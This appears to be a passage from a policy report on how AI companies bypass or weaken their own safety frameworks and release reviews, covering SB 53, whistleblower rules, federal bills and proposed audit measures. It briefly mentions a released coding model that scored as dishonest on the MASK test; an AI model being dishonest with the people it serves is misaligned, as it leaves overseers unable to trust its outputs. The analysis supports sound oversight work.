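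The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a long-standing legal claim against conduct that endangers the public, and it doesn't depend on what a company promised in a safety framework. The case may therefore end without resolving what OpenAI's framework required in February.

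### Holding a company to rules it can rewrite

SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the details that make a framework useful. OpenAI, for example, might have avoided the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by writing a vaguer rule. If a company promises outside testers 20 working days and gives them 19, it has broken its framework and could face a fine. A company that promises them "adequate time" could give them three days and argue that this was adequate.

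A company can also delete an inconvenient rule. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The law does not forbid such changes, but a developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model the next week and publish the new wording after the launch. The company would find it hard to hide this completely, because the report due at release must summarise the steps it took to follow its framework.

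Johnston described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about the plan and not violating it.

The argument for this approach is that disclosure lets the public see weak rules and lets the state punish companies that break their own. Before SB 53, a company that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might therefore reduce a fine but not rule one out.

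The February dispute supports the first half of this argument. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, and the Midas Project found the discrepancy within five days. A regulator could compare the two documents just as easily. The second half has much less support, since nobody is known to have paid a fine over GPT-5.3-Codex. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than a day's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. A fine of 3% of turnover under EU law would equal about 11 days' revenue.

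New York may have a partial remedy for vagueness. If a developer has to describe its procedures in detail, the state could argue that a promise of "adequate time" does not comply. The state's new office could also require companies to report how much time testers had. But the office could not use its reporting power to make a company keep a strong rule that the company had openly decided to drop.

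### Protection for whistleblowers

The Midas Project could work from public documents because OpenAI had disclosed how it interpreted its framework. Outsiders would not see that a developer had skipped a test or that a manager had deleted a reviewer's warning, so the attorney general will probably need help from the developer's employees to find such violations.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also order temporary protection while the case continues, which helps employees who could run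 out of money while waiting years for a verdict.

Employees may make such a report only to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, not to journalists or outside safety groups. The law might therefore not protect outside contacts like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Staff whose jobs this law doesn't cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

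Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. As with Anthropic's internal reporting system, the company does not have to delay a launch while it investigates. A model can also go from its first safety test to launch in less than a quarter.

### Three proposals in Congress

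The US has no comparable federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a growing consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. By October 2026, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

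Some members of Congress want the government to be able to block dangerous AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would allow this, none of which is law. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
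- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also limit how fast models' abilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

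Of the three, only the MONITOR Act would make release depend on government approval. Under the other two, as Transformer describes them, a company could go ahead with a release unless the government intervened. OpenAI's board committee has a similar power to intervene in launches, and the same weakness, since a launch does not have to wait for the committee's approval.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the bill has changed considerably since then. The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it.

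In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier, longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative" because it would have overridden so many state laws. That draft also defined reportable incidents more broadly, without requiring actual harm (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

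### Should release need government approval?

An approval requirement would give the release decision to someone who does not profit from the launch. It would also require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas a power to block requires the government to show that it is dangerous. Because the requirement would bind every developer selling in the US, a company would lose much less by waiting, since its rivals would have to wait too. That answers the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

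A serious objection is that the government may not be able to carry out the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for a similar requirement, argues that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute also counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

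Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers private verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He called for a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but developers might choose the verifier least likely to delay a release. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers to developers.

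Even with more staff, a government laboratory would have had the same trouble as METR in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval could then depend on an official's general impression, which a company or a politician might try to influence.

These are good reasons to require approval only for major new models, with an exception for urgent fixes, which a company's own veto also needs. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision entirely to the developer, which has the same trouble measuring its models and also wants to sell them.

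Congress would also have to decide how long the regulator could take. Without a deadline, an understaffed office could hold up a useful model for months, but a deadline might lead reviewers to rush their final checks, as FDA reviewers may have done. If Congress set a deadline, it would need to specify what happens when reviewers miss it. A company that could release its model anyway would have a reason to answer the reviewers' questions slowly.

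## Measuring how often reviews are bypassed

A regulator deciding how closely to supervise AI developers would want to know how often they bypass their own release reviews. The obvious measure is a bypass rate, the share of covered releases in which a company skipped a required review step, finished it late, cut it short or overruled the reviewer. Companies do not publish this rate, and outsiders cannot calculate it because they rarely know which steps a release required or when reviewers finished them.

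Daily AI Bites' *SAFETY COLLAPSE*, a web page from April 2026, gives a figure for how often reviews are bypassed, but the figure is worthless. The page claims that major AI companies overrode or modified 73% of their safety evaluations, then describes the same 73% as the share of reviews in which a company released a model despite advice to delay. These measures differ, since a company might modify an evaluation to improve it. The page attributes the figure to another outlet's investigation but gives no documents, sample size or method, and no other source seems to support it.

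### What the existing scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count of kept promises. It turns the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. The researchers looked for answers in material that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

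The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so the average does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Some of the points are also too generous, because companies that make no audio or image models still got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. This helped give that commitment the highest average, 92%.

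Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the 17% figure can be right, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

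These grades combine written rules, published research, benchmark scores and whistleblower policies, so a company could raise its grade without changing how it reviews releases. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Its grading sheet lists Google DeepMind's safety framework as still being implemented, while the company said in its survey answer that the framework was fully implemented.

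The survey answers come closer to measuring bypasses than the grades do. Five of the nine companies replied. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using its most capable model widely before outsiders finished testing it. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests. It chose the answer that its documentation described all such changes, but added that the model card summary had not mentioned them. A scorecard that recorded only the chosen answer would not have shown the omission.

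The survey also asked for the longest time any outside tester had with the model. A company that gave one tester 15 days and five others three days each could truthfully answer "more than two weeks".

Trackers of the Seoul commitments mostly check whether companies have published a safety framework and what it contains. The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories in February 2025 and found that most had not fully kept their commitments. No later edition of that tracker seems to be available. METR counted 20 signatories by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had still not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

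Another scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), grades the text of the frameworks in detail. One company received 25% for its commitment to share test results, partly because it wrote only that it would "plan to continue" doing so. This helps identify weak promises, but a company can score well and then ignore its framework.

### Six measures

It would be more informative to measure each kind of weakness separately.

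| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Skipped steps | Required steps left out ÷ all required steps |
| Report delay | Date of first safety report − date of first outside access |
| Testing time | Working days testers had ÷ stated minimum |
| Overruled objections | Formal objections overruled ÷ formal objections decided |
| Scope exclusions | Launches ruled out of scope ÷ all launches considered |
| Delays and stops | Covered releases that the review delayed or stopped ÷ covered releases reviewed |

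A company should publish the report delay in days for each release and also list the releases with no report. An average could hide one very late report among many punctual ones.

Only days of proper access to a near-final model should count as testing time. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 0.15 of the 20 in the EU's code of practice. Even that ratio could overstate how much testing a company allowed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside researchers often share one rate-limited connection to a model and run out of capacity before they can finish a large test.

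An objection should count as formal if a reviewer puts it in writing and asks for a delay, another test or a stronger safeguard. Withdrawn objections should be counted separately, because a company could otherwise reduce its share of overruled objections by pressing reviewers to change their minds, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch.

The last measure includes only delays caused by the review. A launch delayed by a shortage of computing power, for example, is not evidence about the company's reviewers.

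### Why one combined number would mislead

Suppose two companies each make 20 covered releases in a year. One publishes the reports for three releases one day late. The other, on three releases, overrules reviewers who thought the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies have a bypass rate of 15%.

Giving the more serious failures extra weight would help a little, but somebody would have to decide how many late reports equal one overruled warning, and no evidence could settle that. A company could also improve its total by fixing the easiest problem, which would probably be late publication, while still overruling its reviewers.

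Some of the measures also affect each other. If a company rules its most awkward launches out of scope, the bypass rate falls because it no longer counts them. A high share of delays and stops is not clearly good or bad in general, because it could mean that reviewers are strict or that engineers keep submitting models that are not ready. The bypass rate is still a reasonable headline figure if the six measures appear beside it.

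### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer considers 26 launches over two years and rules six out of scope. The other 20 are covered releases, and each requires ten review steps.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Late reports | 3 of 20 (5, 12 and 40 days late) | 15% |
| Testing time | Median of 12 working days against a minimum of 20 | 0.6 |
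| Overruled objections | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Scope exclusions | 6 of 26 | 23% |
| Delays and stops | 0 of 20 | 0% |

If the records are complete, the company published exactly 15% of its reports late. Its underlying tendency to publish late is still uncertain, and so is how many late reports to expect from its next 20 releases. A company that is late 10% of the time could easily have had three late reports out of 20 by chance.

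A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. For a share *p* of *n* releases, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, the range is about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a lower end just below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

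So the company's true rate of late reports could be anywhere from about one in 20 to more than one in three. A rival with six late reports out of 20 would have an interval of about 15% to 52%. The two ranges overlap too much to support ranking the companies, even though one was late twice as often. The calculation also treats each release as independent of the others. If all three late reports came from the same hectic month, the 20 releases provide less information than 20 independent ones would. The share of objections overruled is even more uncertain, at about 12% to 77%, because there were only five objections.

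A count of zero needs a different calculation. If the review stopped or delayed a proportion *s* of releases in the long run, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be (1 − *s*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 14%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A review that holds back one release in eight could therefore plausibly have let all 20 through. Outsiders could put the rate below 5% with the same confidence only after 59 releases in a row without a delay or stop.

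Even then, they would not know whether the reviewers were lax. All 59 models might have been safe, or engineers might have fixed any problems before the formal review because they expected the reviewers to find them.

### Launches that escape the count

In this example, the scope exclusions alone could make a large difference to the rate of late or missing reports. If the six excluded launches should have been covered, and the company published no report on any of them, nine of 26 reports were late or missing, which raises the rate from 15% to 35%.

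In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a real dispute of this kind. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that further tests had confirmed its safety.

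Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google's report was seven days late. By Google's account, there was no new model to report on, though there may still have been an update that needed new tests. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, or therefore how to record the case.

xAI caused a similar problem in August 2025. A week after it published its rule against releasing models that were dishonest on at least half of the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This was either a scope exclusion or a broken rule, depending on whether one accepts that argument.

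The wording of a promise can also change how many launches it covers. Wang and colleagues point out that when eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023, the text covered models more powerful than the company's own best and no longer referred to the industry frontier. The new wording would include almost every new flagship.

The best remedy is to list every launch, give the reason for each exclusion, and calculate the measures with and without the excluded launches. The argument about scope hardly matters if the results are close, but if they are far apart, as in the example, an auditor can start with the excluded launches.

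A company should record both when its staff start using a model widely and when it releases the model to the public, then calculate testing time and skipped steps separately for each stage. OpenAI's outside testers may have finished before customers got the model, but staff were using it widely by then, so the tests were late for internal deployment even if they were on time for the public release.

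### Reviews that pass everything

A review that never delays anything might be a formality. Counting more releases to find out would take a long time, since few developers will make 59 major releases soon.

It would be quicker for an auditor to plant a fault. The auditor could give the reviewers a model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, or a safety report with a serious test missing, and see whether they objected. Anthropic has already used deliberately dangerous models to check its testing methods, and the same exercise could also be used to check the decision that follows the tests. This works only if the reviewers don't know which case is planted, which is difficult in a small team where everybody knows what is about to launch.

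It also helps to count the changes that reviewers obtain without delaying a release. Getting a filter strengthened two weeks before launch is useful, but a measure of delayed and stopped releases would not count it.

### Leaks, silence and candour

Most of the known cases of a company weakening a review are from OpenAI. That may be partly because its reviews are weaker, but unusually many of its former employees have also been willing to talk, and a lawsuit put several of its former leaders and staff under oath. Another company could bypass as many reviews without the public finding out if its staff stayed loyal and it faced no lawsuits.

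Leaks also come disproportionately from people who lost an argument, since a reviewer whose objection led to a delay has little reason to call a journalist. Companies, by contrast, announce pauses that make them look careful and seldom mention the requests for a pause that they refused. Both kinds of account can show that something happened, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many uneventful reviews took place.

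Companies that disclose more can also look worse. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely rather than after, and based this advice partly on OpenAI's own survey answer. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the institute had no survey admissions from them to cite. Anthropic also exposed itself to criticism by publishing a list of its own lapses.

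A simple count of known violations treats a company that discloses nothing as if it had committed none. Scorecards can make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues gave no points where they found no evidence, so a company that acted but disclosed nothing would score the same as one that did not act.

It would be fairer to report the unknowns. Suppose, again with invented figures, that outsiders find that a company published 12 of 20 reports on time and three late, but cannot find dates for the other five. The share of late reports is then between 15% and 40%. The company has some reason to release the missing dates to narrow that range, at least if most of those reports were on time.

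### A record for each release

All six measures could come from one short record, which the company would fill in as the review proceeds.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rule version | The document and version that applied, and any change since the previous release |
| Scope decision | Whether the rule covers the launch, who decided, and why |
| Model version | Identifiers for the version tested and the version released, including system prompt and filters |
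| Dates | Start and end of each required step, broad staff use, first outside access, and publication of the safety report |
| Objections | What each reviewer asked for, in the reviewer's own words, and what happened to the request |
| Overrides | Who overruled the objection, when, and for what reason |
| Sign-offs | Who approved each stage, when, and on what conditions |

Identifying which rules apply to a release can be difficult because a developer may have more than one set. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A release could satisfy one and violate the other, so a bypass rate means little unless readers know which document it is based on.

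To identify the model version, the company could use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Matching codes would show that customers got the model that testers examined. If the codes differed, someone would have to explain why, though the change might be as minor as the one Google DeepMind described.

Each entry in the review record needs an automatic date and time, and nobody should be able to edit the entry afterwards. Corrections should appear as new entries. Without these protections, a company could finish a review after the launch and record it as finished beforehand.

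Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may censor themselves when they expect an outsider to examine their work. A reviewer might raise a doubt aloud instead of recording it, which would make the share of overruled objections look lower than it is. Auditors should therefore be suspicious of a company that has made many releases and recorded no objections.

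### Who could hold and audit it

The company has to create the record, but the team responsible for the launch should not control it. A compliance officer who reports to the board could keep it, and the board's safety committee could receive a copy before each release. A copy deposited outside the company, such as with the EU's AI Office or New York's new office, would be harder to alter.

The dates, the rule version and the number of objections and overrides could be enough for most of the public, and they reveal very little that a rival could use. The full text of the objections might describe a way around a safeguard, so it should go only to the board, the auditor and the regulator.

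Homewood and colleagues consider several kinds of auditor, including accounting firms, law firms, security firms and organisations that test AI models. One of their suggestions is to pair a large accounting firm with a testing organisation for a review every 12 months. That pairing would suit this record well because accountants are good at checking dates and signatures, while a testing organisation could judge whether the tested model was close enough to the released one and whether steps marked as finished had been completed.

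The two firms would also need to interview staff, because an accurate record can still be incomplete. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. The auditor should also compare the record with the company's server logs, which show when people outside the company first used each model, to find launches that were never recorded. An unrecorded launch would be the most serious finding, and the auditor could not detect it from the record alone.

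Giving outside auditors access carries a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But auditors could check nearly everything in this record without access to the model's weights or the most sensitive test questions, so the risk should be smaller than for an outside safety test. The cost should be modest, at least for companies that can afford to train frontier models. Anthropic already pays for a yearly check of its procedures, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has committed to commissioning such reviews.

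This kind of audit does not measure whether the rules were any good. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy. Auditors could partly address this problem by checking each release against both the rules in force at the time and the rules from a year earlier. If a company had weakened its rules, its bypass rate might be zero under the newer rules and much higher under the older ones. The company could still argue that the older rules were mistaken, but it would have to make that argument about particular releases.
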